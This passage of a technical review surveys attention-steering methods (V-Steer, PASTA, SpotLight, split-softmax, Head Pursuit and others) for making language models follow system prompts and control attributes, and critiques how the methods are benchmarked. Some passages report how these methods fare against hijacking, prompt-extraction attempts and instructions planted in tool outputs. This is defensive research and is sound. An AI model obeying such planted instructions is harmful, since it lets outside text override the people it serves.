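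|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 7–11% | 9–10% | 4–18% |
| "You must always follow this constraint" added | 11–18% | 9–12% | 25–32% |
| V-Steer | 79–86% | 70–76% | 75–92% |
| V-Steer on whole messages | 49–84% | 69–74% | 80–89% |

Attention reweighting with PASTA's rule reached 58% to 79% on this test, below V-Steer in every setting. Both methods had the same tuning budget, so this is decent evidence for editing values, at least when the aim is also to suppress a competing instruction.

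The method in the first V-Steer row requires knowing exactly which words conflict, and Zeng and colleagues found those by matching text from the benchmark. The method in the last row boosts the whole system message and suppresses the whole user message, without identifying the conflicting words. It usually does about as well, except in one version with Llama-3.1-8B, where obedience fell to 49%.

The same edit can favour either instruction. When a user's message contained contradictory requests from a "CEO" and an "intern", Zeng and colleagues boosted the intern's. Across this and two similar framings, V-Steer reduced how often the models followed the more authoritative request from 31–61% of cases to 8–23%.

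### Comparison with training

The usual way to make a model prioritize system instructions is to train it on examples of conflicting instructions. Zeng and colleagues compared V-Steer with HieraCRO, a 2026 training method, on IHEval, a broader benchmark that also includes conflicts with earlier messages and tool outputs. In the table, "Reminder" means a paragraph in the prompt that states the order of priority.

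| Model | Unsteered | HieraCRO | V-Steer | V-Steer and reminder | Whole messages and reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.8 | 41.8 | 37.0 | 33.0 | 27.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.4 | 46.5 | 38.3 | 47.6 | 45.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 29.1 | 52.5 | 53.8 | 54.2 | 39.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 42.8 | 65.2 | 63.8 | 65.6 | 47.7 |

With the reminder, V-Steer scores slightly higher than HieraCRO in three of the four models. Without it, V-Steer scores higher only in Qwen2.5-14B. The comparison also favours V-Steer because it gets the location of the conflicting text from the benchmark's records, while a trained model has to infer it. When V-Steer uses whole messages instead, it scores lower than HieraCRO in all four models, even with the reminder.

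Results also vary widely between kinds of conflict, which the averages don't show. In Llama-3.1-8B, V-Steer followed formatting rules better than the best trained model (70.8 against 64.9). But on safety tasks it scored 39.1, while a model trained on conflicts built from 1,850 real system prompts scored 85.5. When instructions were planted in a tool's output, V-Steer scored 0, or 11 with the reminder, although the same model scores 91 when nothing is planted. This is a serious problem for anyone hoping to use V-Steer to protect an AI agent that reads web pages or files.

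Tuning on the average would also miss such differences. When Zeng and colleagues went from the weakest to the strongest boost they tried, at one fixed level of suppression, the score for resisting hijacking rose from 30 to 90 while the score for classifying text fell from 95 to 27. The overall average fell only from 42.0 to 38.7.

### The cost when nothing conflicts

Most requests contain no conflict, so a method that is always on shouldn't affect them. Zeng and colleagues tested this on general benchmarks, using the whole-message version because there were no conflicting phrases to mark. At the default strength, Llama-3.1-8B fell from 66.1% to 57.6% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. It also lost about 2 points each on one test of instruction following and one of reasoning. The MMLU loss isn't surprising, because the question is in the user's message and V-Steer cuts the values there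 to a quarter.

A gentler setting, which multiplies the user's values by 0.75, lowers the MMLU score by only 1.9 points. Obedience on the simplest version of the controlled test is then 60.6%, compared with 82.9% at the default and 6.8% without steering. Mild suppression is worth using because removing it lowers obedience to 42.5% and leaves the MMLU loss unchanged.

Zeng and colleagues also ran V-Steer on IHEval prompts in which the user's instruction agreed with the system's. The average score fell only from 55.6 to 53.6, but two safety scores fell much further, from 66.2 to 57.6 for resistance to hijacking and from 64.1 to 56.6 for resistance to attempts to extract protected information. V-Steer should therefore run only when instructions conflict, which requires a way to detect conflicts. V-Auto, an automatic version that finds the two spans by grouping heads with similar attention patterns,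 can't do this because it always looks for two competing spans. Even on prompts with a conflict, it reached only 29% to 58% on the controlled test.

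## Long conversations, and traits that no instruction states

Most of the tests described so far end after one reply, but a system prompt has to work for a whole conversation, and every new message adds text that competes with it for attention. Some traits are hard to get from any prompt because no text states them, which leaves no span to boost. Researchers have tried stronger or growing boosts for the first problem and changing the outputs of selected attention heads for the second.

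### Why an instruction loses attention

Suppose a head spreads its attention evenly over all $n$ tokens in the context, and $P$ of them belong to the instruction. The instruction's attention mass is then $\pi = P/n$. A 50-token instruction gets 10% of the attention in a 500-token context and 1% in a 5,000-token context.

A constant bias raises the instruction's share of attention but doesn't stop it from falling as the text grows. With a multiplier $M$, a $P$-token instruction in an $n$-token text has a share of $MP/(MP + n - P)$, which is close to $MP/n$ when the text is long. With $M = 5$, the share of a 50-token instruction falls to about 1% at 25,000 tokens instead of at 5,000.

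To hold the share steady, the bias has to grow with the length of the text:

$$B = s \log\frac{n}{P}, \qquad M = \left(\frac{n}{P}\right)^{s}$$

With a strength $s$ of 1, the instruction's share levels off at one half. With $s$ between 0 and 1 it still falls, but more slowly. For a 50-token instruction:

| Tokens in the context | No bias | Constant, M = 5 | Growing, s = 0.5 | Growing, s = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
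| 500 | 0.10 | 0.36 | 0.26 | 0.53 |
| 5,000 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| 50,000 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.03 | 0.50 |

Real heads spread their attention unevenly, but Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) show in *LaPA²* that the instruction's share still falls at least as fast as $1/n$ if the average unnormalised weight of its tokens stays within a fixed multiple of the average for the other tokens. They also measured GPT-2 Medium's attention to a control phrase at the start of a text, and a curve of this shape fitted the measurements well.

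Li and colleagues, who devised split-softmax, saw a different pattern in one of LLaMA2-7B's 1,024 attention heads. Over 12 conversations, the system prompt's share of attention stayed almost flat while the model wrote a reply and dropped sharply from one reply to the next. They explain this with a simplified transformer, in which the model's own tokens stay within a narrow cone of directions around the system prompt's tokens, while a user's tokens widen the cone. The explanation seems incomplete, because extra tokens inside the cone would also take attention from the system prompt. The model's other heads may also behave differently.

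### Two chatbots talking for eight rounds

In 2024, Li and colleagues tested whether chatbots keep following their system prompts. They wrote 100 system prompts that set a language, a character, an answer format, a fact to remember or a way of answering multiple-choice questions. They paired each prompt with a test question and a short program that scores the answer from 0 to 1. For "Always reply in French", for example, the question was what to do in London as a tourist, and the score was the estimated probability that the answer was in French.

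Two copies of the same model, with different system prompts, then talked to each other for eight rounds. To measure obedience at a given round, Li and colleagues replaced the latest message to one copy with that copy's test question. They left the answer out of the conversation, so testing at one round couldn't affect the next.

In 200 conversations, LLaMA2-chat-70B gradually stopped following its own system prompt and began to follow its partner's, which it could infer only from the partner's messages. GPT-3.5 drifted less, but its adherence to its own prompt still fell by about 10%. Both models are long out of date, so these figures are weak evidence of how quickly a current model drifts.

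Li and colleagues then compared three remedies in LLaMA2-chat-70B:

- **Split-softmax** raises the system prompt's attention mass to a power below 1.
- **Repetition** inserts the system prompt again before some or all of the user's messages.
- **Classifier-free guidance** runs the model with and without the system prompt and exaggerates the difference between the two predictions.

Each remedy has a strength setting, and raising it increases the side effects. To compare the remedies fairly, Li and colleagues also asked questions from MMLU, the general-knowledge test, partway through the conversations, and compared obedience at settings that lowered MMLU accuracy by about the same amount. All three remedies increased obedience but lowered accuracy. For a given loss of accuracy, split-softmax produced at least as much obedience as the other two, and it produced more when a larger loss was acceptable.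 This comparison used only five system prompts, one of each kind, in 20 ordered pairs, and the paper shows the results as curves without a table of scores.

The results over time are less favourable to split-softmax. Guidance worked very well in the first round and then faded. Split-softmax did better than repetition early in the conversation, but repetition did better in the later rounds, where drift is the bigger problem. This may be because split-softmax still lets attention to the system prompt decline. If the prompt's attention mass would otherwise fall from 0.10 to 0.01, split-softmax with $k = 0.5$ lets it fall from 0.32 to 0.10. Repetition adds new copies as the conversation grows, so under even attention the copies together keep a roughly constant share, and they sit closer to the reply. Repetition uses more context space, which was scarcer in 2024 than it is now.

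### How a prompt's trace fades

Attention weights are an imperfect measure of a prompt's influence. In *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, Xiang (2026) instead measured what remains of the prompt in the hidden states. Xiang ran a model on two different prompts, each followed by the same human-written text, so any difference between the hidden states on that text must come from the prompts. Xiang averaged this difference over several continuations and tracked it as the text grew.

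The trace faded roughly as a power of the number of tokens $t$ since the prompt:

$$\text{trace} \propto t^{-a}$$

In trained models, $a$ was mostly between 0.55 and 0.7 beyond the first layers. At $a = 0.6$, a text ten times as long leaves a quarter of the trace, and one a hundred times as long leaves 6%. The models were small (160 million to 1.5 billion parameters), and the texts ran to about 2,000 tokens. The models had not been trained to follow instructions, and such training might change the rate.

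Attention spread evenly across tokens would by itself give $a = 1$, and the first layer of trained models came close to that in most cases. Deeper layers can also get information about the prompt from later tokens that have already absorbed some of it, which Xiang calls relay. In an untrained version of Pythia-160m, relay accounted for 73% to 97% of the late trace beyond the first layer. Training weakened relay early on, so the prompt's trace faded faster in trained models than in untrained ones.

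A bigger difference between two prompts leaves a bigger trace at first, but the trace fades at almost the same relative rate. In the last layer of trained Pythia-160m, $a$ was 0.70 for two unrelated sentences and 0.69 for sentences that differed in one word.

A model can keep obeying an instruction after its trace has faded, because the text the model has already written can lead it to continue in the same way. Xiang let models write freely and trained a classifier to tell from a short window of text which of two prompts had started it. When the prompts differed in language, the classifier was still right after 512 tokens 81% of the time for one model and 84% for another, where guessing gives 50%. It could no longer recognise a changed detail, a paraphrase or a change of genre. Once a model has written several sentences in French, those sentences are a reason to continue in French. An instruction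 to refuse a certain topic has no such support if the topic first comes up after an hour of conversation, so tests that tell a model which language to use may underestimate how badly other instructions fade.

### A boost that grows with the text

Xiang next added the growing bias to the prompt's attention scores in Pythia-160m, leaving out the first token, which often serves as the attention sink. As a control, Xiang applied a bias of the same average strength to an equally long stretch at the start of the continuation. Higher perplexity means that a model predicts a text less well.

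| Strength s | Exponent a, prompt boosted | Rise in perplexity | Exponent a, other text boosted | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.65 | – | 0.65 | – |
| 0.5 | 0.48 | 2.6% | 0.63 | 1.3% |
| 1 | 0.25 | 16.1% | 0.53 | 10.3% |

The growing bias slowed the fading far more than the control did, which is good evidence that the falling share of attention causes much of the fading. The control also had some effect, probably because the first words after the prompt already carry information about the prompt. Tuning the bias separately for each head stopped the fading but raised perplexity by at least 140%.

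To test whether a slower fade improves instruction following, Xiang gave instruction-tuned models the system prompt "answer only in French" and had them write 2,048 tokens. With $s = 0.5$, the share of texts entirely in French rose from 31% to 94% in Qwen2.5-0.5B. In the larger Qwen2.5-1.5B, it rose from 84% to between 94% and 100%, depending on the boost. A constant bias with the same average worked equally well in the larger model.

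The boost also made the larger model discuss its instructions more often. The share of texts that did so in their second half rose from 19% to between 56% and 69%. The test partly caused this by forcing the model to keep writing after its story had ended, and much of the discussion was filler. A constant bias led to less discussion of the instructions.

A second test avoided the forced length. Qwen2.5-1.5B wrote a story over eight turns, while a user asked in English for each new chapter. There were 32 conversations for each setting:

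| Bias | French share, last three turns | Conversations entirely in French |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 78% |
| Growing, s = 0.1 | 0.90 | 84% |
| Constant, same average | 0.94 | 84% |
| Growing, s = 0.25 | 0.96 | 91% |
| Constant, same average | 0.94 | 88% |

Without a boost, the French share was between 0.81 and 0.87 after the first turn. All four boosts seem to help, but 78% and 91% are 25 and 29 conversations out of 32, and chance could easily produce that gap. Xiang therefore describes the differences as trends. Echo stayed at its normal level in the late turns, and most of the extra echo came in the first reply. The constant bias caused more echo there than the growing one, with 12.9 instruction-related words per thousand against 8.6 at the higher strength.

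The two tests seem to give conflicting results about which bias causes more echo, but timing may explain the difference. When both biases have the same average strength, the constant bias is stronger than the growing one at the beginning and weaker at the end. The first test measured echo in the second half of a long text, whereas the excess echo in the second test came in the first reply.

Xiang concludes that extra attention to the instruction helps and that the shape of the boost doesn't matter much. The two shapes are also very similar at these strengths. For a 50-token prompt and $s = 0.25$, the growing multiplier rises only from 1.8 to 3.2 as the context goes from 500 to 5,000 tokens, while a constant bias with the same average has a multiplier of 2.6. A test on thirty-two conversations could hardly detect a difference between them. Any real difference should appear in much longer texts,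 where the growing multiplier exceeds the constant one by more and more.

### Keeping a text positive for 512 tokens

LaPA² uses the same growing bias to control the sentiment or topic of a text. Yang and colleagues put a control phrase such as "Very positive:" before an opening such as "Once upon a time" and let GPT-2 Medium continue. For topics, they used trained vectors instead of words. They applied the bias, with $s = 0.5$, in every head of every layer.

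They applied it to three existing methods. One simply adds the phrase, and Con-Prefix does the same with prefixes trained to contrast opposite attributes. Air-Decoding compares the model's predictions under opposite phrases and adjusts the next-word probabilities accordingly. A classifier then judged whether each text had the right sentiment:

| Method | Accuracy at 64 tokens | Accuracy at 512 tokens | Perplexity at 512 tokens |
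|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase only | 67.5 → 72.5 | 64.6 → 73.3 | 23.7 → 35.7 |
| Con-Prefix | 83.7 → 85.7 | 79.1 → 82.7 | 21.9 → 32.2 |
| Air-Decoding | 96.1 → 97.7 | 89.1 → 94.3 | 21.7 → 33.7 |

The gains are larger in the longer texts, as expected if the control phrase loses influence over time. Yang and colleagues also split Air-Decoding's unboosted 512-token texts in half and found the right sentiment in 92.5% of the first halves but only 74.9% of the second halves.

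Perplexity rose by about half. This figure can't be compared with Xiang's 2.6%, because it was computed on the generated text using a larger model, while Xiang measured how well the steered model predicted human text. On a five-point scale, however, human raters scored the boosted texts about the same for fluency and about 0.2 higher for matching the wanted attribute. Lower perplexity doesn't always mean better text. In topic control with the plain prefix, boosting reduced perplexity at 512 tokens from 12.5 to 9.2 but made the text more repetitive, with the proportion of distinct three-word sequences falling from 0.56 to 0.37.

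The Air-Decoding result also doesn't isolate the effect of boosting the control phrase, because Yang and colleagues boosted the story's opening as well, in a run of the model without the phrase. At 256 tokens, boosting only the phrase raised accuracy from 94.0% to 95.4% and left perplexity almost unchanged. Adding the second boost raised accuracy to 98.1% and perplexity from 21.9 to 33.9, so boosting the opening accounted for about two thirds of the accuracy gain and almost all of the rise in perplexity. In a test of avoiding toxic language, where the openings were themselves toxic, the second boost increased toxicity. With one method, the average toxicity score rose from 27.1 to 35.2.

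Yang and colleagues also compared the growing bias with a constant one at 256 tokens. They set the constant to the value that the growing bias reaches at 128. Perplexity is in brackets:

| Bias | Phrase only | Air-Decoding |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.1% (25.1) | 94.0% (22.3) |
| Constant | 79.1% (41.6) | 95.4% (36.9) |
| Growing | 76.9% (36.8) | 98.1% (33.9) |

They favour the growing bias, which has the lower perplexity in both columns. But the constant bias was more accurate with the phrase alone. It was also slightly stronger on average, which could explain both its higher accuracy and its higher perplexity there. The result is compatible with Xiang's view that the shape of the bias matters little over a short text. Making the bias grow much faster does matter, though. When it grew in proportion to length, Air-Decoding's perplexity reached 377 and its accuracy fell to 89.4%.

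In the same experiment, boosting all 24 of GPT-2 Medium's layers raised accuracy with the phrase alone by 8.7 points. Boosting only the lower half, the upper half or every second layer raised it by 2 to 3 points. Yang and colleagues kept the strength per layer fixed, so the partial versions were also weaker overall. A stronger bias in half the layers might have closed some of the gap.

### Finding heads by their vocabulary

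A growing bias still needs a phrase to boost. When no phrase expresses the wanted trait, one alternative is to find heads that promote it and multiply their whole output by a number. Basile, Maiorca and colleagues (2025), in *Head Pursuit*, choose heads by the words that their outputs favour:

1. Collect words typical of the trait. For toxicity, Llama 3.1 picked toxic words out of replies by Mistral-7B, the model to be changed.
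2. Look up each word in the matrix that turns the final hidden state into word scores. Its row there is a direction in the hidden state that makes the word more likely.
3. Record each head's output on many prompts.
4. Approximate those outputs with the word directions, adding one direction at a time. Each new direction is the one that best matches what the earlier ones left unexplained. They usually stopped after 50.
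5. Rank the heads by how much of the variation in their output this approximation explains.

They then multiplied the outputs of the top heads by −1, so that heads that had pushed toward toxic words now pushed away from them. The table shows the number of toxic replies relative to the unmodified model, on two sets of prompts written or selected to provoke toxicity. The random heads came from the same layers in the same numbers, and their figures are medians over ten draws.

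| Heads reversed | RealToxicityPrompts, chosen | Random | TET, chosen | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.83 | 1.02 | 0.83 | 0.97 |
| 16 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.95 |
| 32 | 0.66 | 1.13 | 0.49 | 0.95 |

Reversing 32 of the model's 1,024 heads (about 3%) cut toxic replies by 34% on the first set and 51% on the second. Reversing random heads did little or made things worse, so the choice of heads clearly matters. A simpler method, which scores heads by how strongly they raise the toxic words on average, cut toxic replies by 29% and 32%, so the elaborate ranking matters less on the first set.

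Basile and colleagues judged toxicity with a classifier and with a count of toxic words that they had not used to choose the heads. Neither measure would show whether a reply had become useless. Their work on image captions is more reassuring, because they also compared the captions with human descriptions. Reversing 16 heads in LLaVA-NeXT-7B almost eliminated colour words, and captions kept over 80% of their original quality score. For example, "A small dachshund wearing a pink sweater" became "A small dachshund wearing a sweater".

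Amplifying heads also worked. Multiplying the outputs of 32 heads by 5 increased the number of words for colours, sentiments or quantities, depending on the heads chosen, by more than 60%, with little loss of caption quality. With 16 colour heads amplified, the caption described the dachshund as "a black and brown dog wearing a pink sweater".

All these traits show up in characteristic words, and it's unclear how the method would find heads for a trait such as honesty, which has no vocabulary of its own. Sadasivan tried to make two small models more likely to admit uncertainty by weakening heads, and failed, which suggests that such traits are harder to steer. One possible reason is that admitting uncertainty is useful only when the model is likely to be wrong. A fixed change to some heads can make expressions of doubt more common, but it can't limit them to those cases. Sadasivan's classifier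 for correct answers also did little better than guessing on new prompts, so there may have been no usable signal to amplify.

### A dose-response test on cultural associations

Floro and Benedetto (2026), in *Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models*, looked for heads behind a more specific habit. In a typical question from their benchmark, a festival needs a speaker on Feng Shui, and the model can choose a Chinese person, a Caucasian American with equal experience, or either. The benchmark's correct answer is the Chinese person, but models usually answer "either". If the talk is about cryptocurrency trading, the benchmark's correct answer is "either". Floro and Benedetto take these labels from the benchmark and don't defend them as moral judgments.

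They wrote 847 pairs of prompts that differ only in one person's identity. In one prompt, someone belongs to the culture connected with the topic, and in the other nobody does. The model's preference for "either" is

$$S = \log\frac{P(\text{either})}{P(\text{first person}) + P(\text{second person})}$$

and the difference in $S$ between the two prompts shows how strongly the connection affects the choice.

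In each of four instruction-tuned models, the researchers found two or three heads, in the early middle layers, whose attention from the identity to the topic best distinguished the prompts in a pair. Blocking this attention in those heads reduced the effect of the connection by 12% to 23%. Blocking attention from the unrelated identity slightly increased the effect. None of 400 random sets of heads from the same layers, 100 per model, came close to the chosen heads.

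To test whether more attention produces a stronger effect, they varied the strength continuously. If $o$ is a head's normal output and $o_{\text{cut}}$ is its output with the attention blocked, the new output is

$$o_s = o_{\text{cut}} + s\,(o - o_{\text{cut}})$$

They describe this as scaling part of the head's output, but it also reweights attention. If the topic normally has attention mass $\pi$, then $o_{\text{cut}}$ is the average value of everything else, and as long as $s\pi$ is at most 1, the formula gives exactly the output of a head whose topic has mass $s\pi$. The prompt contains no instruction to boost, but it does name the topic, and the method changes how strongly the identity attends to it.

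They tested values of $s$ from 0 to 3 in the four instruction-tuned models and their four base versions. The effect rose steadily with $s$ in four of the eight. In two base models, it levelled off slightly at high values of $s$. In both versions of Llama-3.1-8B, it dropped substantially at $s = 3$, and in the instruction-tuned version it fell below its normal level. A steady rise is better evidence that the heads carry the effect than a single on-off comparison, but only half of the models showed one across the full range.

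When the instruction-tuned models wrote their answers, the changes were small. The table gives the change in percentage points on cultural questions, followed by the change on neutral ones, where "either" is right:

| Model | s = 0 | s = 2 | s = 3 | s = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | −4.5 / +0.1 | +2.6 / −0.4 | +2.4 / −0.8 | +3.1 / −2.2 |
| Nemo-12B | −2.2 / +0.1 | +1.6 / −0.6 | +2.2 / −0.6 | +4.2 / −2.2 |
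| Llama-3.1-8B | −3.5 / +1.2 | +1.3 / −1.0 | +1.3 / −1.7 | +2.2 / −5.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −2.3 / +0.3 | +2.1 / −0.3 | +2.2 / −0.8 | +3.0 / −1.9 |

A moderate boost helps slightly on cultural questions and lowers scores on neutral ones by less than a point, except in Llama at $s = 2$ and above. At $s = 5$, the models more often pick a person when the topic gives no reason to, which is a mild version of the over-focus problem.

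Lack of knowledge doesn't explain the small gains. When Floro and Benedetto asked directly which identity went with a topic, Gemma-2-9B chose the right one 89% of the time, compared with only 26% in the decisions. Blocking the chosen heads left more than three quarters of the effect in place in every model, so much of the information must take other routes, and other layers may also compensate for the change. The benchmark's rule is easy to put into words, so telling the model to take cultural ties into account would be a natural comparison for anyone who wants a larger change.

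## Checking whether results carry over to other models and tasks

Researchers usually test a steering method on models and tasks of their own choosing, so a published gain may not hold on someone else's model. A claim that attention reweighting works is more convincing if it passes six checks:

1. The baseline is a well-written prompt, and the researchers tried more than one wording.
2. A control applies the same change to random heads, layers or words.
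3. The test examples played no part in choosing the settings, which avoids the selection bias described for layer searches.
4. Competing methods got as much tuning as the new one.
5. Separate scores cover correctness and general ability as well as obedience.
6. The gain appears in several models, preferably from different families.

### What a better prompt or a random target can do

Rearranging a prompt can help as much as steering. In *It Is Not About What You Say*, Shaier, Hunter and von der Wense (2024) gave nine models, from GPT-2 Large to Llama-2-13B, questions about a supplied passage. Putting the passage before the question raised average accuracy from 36.4% to 49.9%. On one set of real Google queries, GPT-J's accuracy rose from 33.3% to 64.5%. They also compared PASTA with placing markers, such as asterisks, around the question or the passage. Adding a few of these markers to the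 prompt worked better than any other method they tested.

Their score counted an answer as correct if it contained the reference answer word for word. By this measure, 58% of Llama 2's answers in one setting were correct, but when they read 100 of those answers, they judged 82% correct. A new prompt may therefore raise the score partly by bringing the wording of answers closer to the reference, and steering could do the same.

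A random control tests whether any disturbance of similar size might also have helped. *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* includes two such controls. Its method, DIRECTER, multiplies the instruction's cached keys by 100 and checks the resulting next token against the unsteered model's probabilities. If the unsteered model gave that token less than half the probability of its most likely token, DIRECTER steers half as many layers and tries again. If no attempt passes, it leaves that step unsteered.

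IFEval has 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as "write in more than 400 words". On this test, DIRECTER raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 77.5% to 81.8%. Accuracy was 80.2% with the layers in random order. It was 79.2% when DIRECTER targeted random words of the prompt instead of the instruction, which is about 40% of the full gain. IFEval prompts are short, so some of the random words were probably part of the instruction. Words from an unrelated passage would make a stricter control.

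### SpotLight's own results

Venkateswaran and Contractor tested SpotLight on seven instruction-tuned models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. The table gives percentages for the unsteered model, PASTA and SpotLight, in that order. On IFEval and ManyIFEval, a prompt counts as correct only if the model follows all of its instructions. Each ManyIFEval prompt has ten instructions. On HotpotQA, an answer counts as correct only if it exactly matches the reference answer.

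| Model | IFEval | ManyIFEval | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 42 / 42 / 53 | 15 / 15 / 19 | 43 / 44 / 49 |
| Mistral-7B | 35 / 32 / 40 | 10 / 12 / 13 | 36 / 38 / 38 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47 / 50 / 54 | 20 / 22 / 26 | 52 / 50 / 58 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42 / 44 / 51 | 16 / 17 / 23 | 54 / 54 / 59 |
| Granite-3.1-8B | 41 / 42 / 48 | 16 / 16 / 22 | 48 / 51 / 52 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 45 / 45 / 54 | 20 / 21 / 28 | 59 / 62 / 64 |
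| Qwen2.5-72B | 49 / 52 / 55 | 21 / 22 / 28 | 61 / 63 / 63 |

SpotLight beat the unsteered model in all 21 cases, by an average of 7.7 points on IFEval, 5.9 on ManyIFEval and 4.3 on HotpotQA. The paper's 26% average improvement is relative, so a rise from 42% to 51% counts as a 21% improvement. PASTA gained only about one point on each test.

The SpotLight paper also tests steering on 300 conversations, written for the study, in which five instructions apply to all five turns. From the first turn to the last, accuracy fell by an average of 18.2% without steering and 9.3% with SpotLight. In the two models tested with repetition, restating the instructions at every turn cut the unsteered drop from about 20% to about 5%. SpotLight still scored higher than repetition, and combining the two scored higher still.

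On a set of harmful requests, SpotLight increased refusals of any kind by 6.2% and use of the required wording, "I cannot answer", by 9.7%. On ComplexBench, which mixes several kinds of instruction, it improved results most for rules about structure and format, but did not improve them for instructions to be helpful or supportive.

### The same method in other hands

*Enhancing Instruction Following* had no official SpotLight code, so it rebuilt the method from the published description. It started with a target of 0.3, which it calls the recommended value. That value probably comes from Venkateswaran and Contractor's preprint of May 2025, where they use 0.3 in the demonstration and say they chose a target for each task from 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. In the version published in 2026, they use 0.1 throughout, including in the demonstration.

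The table compares both studies' results for Llama-3.1-8B. The IFEval columns give the share of prompts in which the model followed every instruction. LIFBench tests instructions about long lists and documents, and its column is an average of three parts. In the maths task, the model must solve a school problem and answer in JSON.

| Method | IFEval, SpotLight paper | IFEval, rebuilt | LIFBench | Maths: valid JSON | Maths: right answer |
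|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 42 | 73.5 | 57.6 | 79.2 | 82.7 |
| Asterisks | – | 75.3 | 58.7 | 83.1 | 82.9 |
| Worked examples in the prompt | – | 74.8 | 51.8 | 98.9 | 87.1 |
| PASTA, α = 0.01 | 44 | 66.7 | 48.8 | 99.2 | 48.1 |
| PASTA, α = 0.1 | – | 76.5 | 58.5 | 98.9 | 62.7 |
| SpotLight, target 0.3 | – | 59.7 | 49.4 | 98.8 | 38.0 |
| SpotLight, target 0.1 | 51 | 76.3 | 57.0 | 95.4 | 78.7 |
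| DIRECTER | – | 78.8 | 62.0 | 99.1 | 86.9 |

At 0.3, SpotLight did much worse than no steering on IFEval. On the maths task it produced nearly perfect JSON, but accuracy fell from 82.7% to 38.0%, a clear case of over-focus. At 0.1, it gained 2.8 points on IFEval but lost 4 points of accuracy on the maths task. Putting worked examples in the prompt gave almost perfect JSON and the highest accuracy on that task, so no steering method improved on it.

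The gain of 2.8 points is much smaller than the 9 points in the SpotLight paper, perhaps because the unsteered scores in that paper are much lower. Llama-3.1-8B starts at 42% there, over 30 points lower than in the other study. Scoring rules can't explain the difference, because the SpotLight paper used the more lenient of IFEval's two rules while the other study averaged both. Even Qwen2.5-72B averages only 55% across the prompt-level and instruction-level scores in the SpotLight paper, less than the 63.9% that Qwen2.5-3B gets in the other study.

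Something in the SpotLight set-up must have lowered the scores. The two studies used different language models to rewrite the prompts with the instructions at the end. The rebuilding study checked its own rewriting and found that it lowered scores by about a point. If the SpotLight rewriting garbled some prompts, or a length limit cut replies short, the baseline could have been low. Steering may then have recovered part of a loss that wouldn't occur with a cleaner set-up.

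The rebuilt version may also differ from the original. Venkateswaran and Contractor found that IFEval scores hardly changed as they raised the target, but the rebuilt method lost 17 points when the target rose from 0.1 to 0.3. In its own paper, SpotLight took a third longer than the unsteered model on IFEval, whereas the rebuilt version more than halved throughput. Only running the original code on the second study's prompts could tell these explanations apart.

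In four other models, the rebuilt SpotLight at 0.1 changed the average IFEval score by −0.7 points (Llama-3.2-1B), −1.1 (Qwen2.5-3B), +2.5 (Qwen2.5-7B) and +0.1 (Qwen2.5-14B). PASTA changed it by −1.6, +1.3, +0.6 and −1.5 in the same models, in the same order. The original paper reported a 10-point gain in this average for Qwen2.5-3B.

PASTA was at a disadvantage in this comparison because the study used only 10 or 11 examples per task to choose PASTA's heads, instead of about 1,000. If each example is scored as right or wrong, ten examples allow only eleven different scores, so most of the 1,024 heads would be tied with others.

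### PASTA on Qwen3 and Gemma 3

*Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting* gave PASTA a more thorough trial on newer models. It chose the heads in three ways: with PASTA's original two-hour search, and with two ways of converting SEKA's much faster choice of key heads into attention heads. The results below are for the base versions of Qwen3:

| Task and model | Unsteered | Original search | SEKA's key heads | Transformed heads |
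|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed facts, 4B | 45.0 | 97.2 | 83.6 | 82.6 |
| Changed facts, 8B | 39.0 | 92.7 | 82.1 | 78.2 |
| Changed facts, 14B | 37.6 | 76.8 | 69.5 | 50.1 |
| Occupations, 4B | 79.8 | 87.8 | 89.6 | 79.3 |
| Occupations, 8B | 76.1 | 81.0 | 86.3 | 77.3 |
| Occupations, 14B | 85.2 | 88.5 | 85.5 | 75.0 |
| Pronouns, 4B | 93.1 | 47.2 | 55.4 | 95.8 |
| Pronouns, 8B | 98.0 | 82.3 | 62.9 | 98.9 |
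| Pronouns, 14B | 98.4 | 91.0 | 85.5 | 78.8 |

PASTA still helps a great deal when the prompt contradicts what the model learned in training, though less in the largest model. In that model, the transformed heads reached only 50.1% on this task, nearly 27 points below the original search, and did worse than no steering on the other two tasks. But transformed heads gave the best pronoun results in the two smaller models. The two-hour search is also risky, since it halved the 4B model's pronoun score.

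The study's main comparison uses the best of PASTA's three results on each measure, which favors PASTA because a user has to choose the heads before seeing the test scores. Even so, PASTA reduced the pronoun score of Gemma-3-12B from 93.9 to 68.5. In the test with one useful passage among thirty, all three sizes of Qwen3 generally did worse with PASTA than without steering.

The pronoun scores can't be compared with those from 2023 because the study replaced the measure. During PASTA's public peer review, someone pointed out that the old measure gave full marks to an empty reply, since an empty reply contains no unchanged pronouns. Some of PASTA's original success on this task could have come from replies that left out text, but it is impossible to tell how much from the old scores. The new score multiplies the share of pronouns changed by the share of the biography's other words that the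 reply keeps. A reply that changes every pronoun but keeps only half of the other words scores 0.5.

### Comparisons run by competitors

Nearly all direct comparisons of these methods come from researchers introducing a competing method. This is true of SpotLight's comparison with PASTA and of the comparisons in the SEKA, DIRECTER, InstABoost and V-Steer papers. Shaier and colleagues are an exception because they had no steering method of their own, though their paper recommends simple markers.

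Researchers who compare their own method with others can bias the results without acting in bad faith. They know their own method well and notice when a setting is wrong, but they may run a rival method with its published defaults on a model those defaults weren't chosen for. They also pick the tasks, and a paper is easier to publish if the new method wins.

The DIRECTER results show how much tuning can matter. With the settings the study took as defaults, DIRECTER leads SpotLight by 19.1 points on IFEval and PASTA by 12.1. After a short search for a better strength, the leads shrink to 2.5 and 2.3 points. With 541 prompts, one standard error at this accuracy is about 1.8 points, so this test doesn't clearly show that DIRECTER is better than either method.

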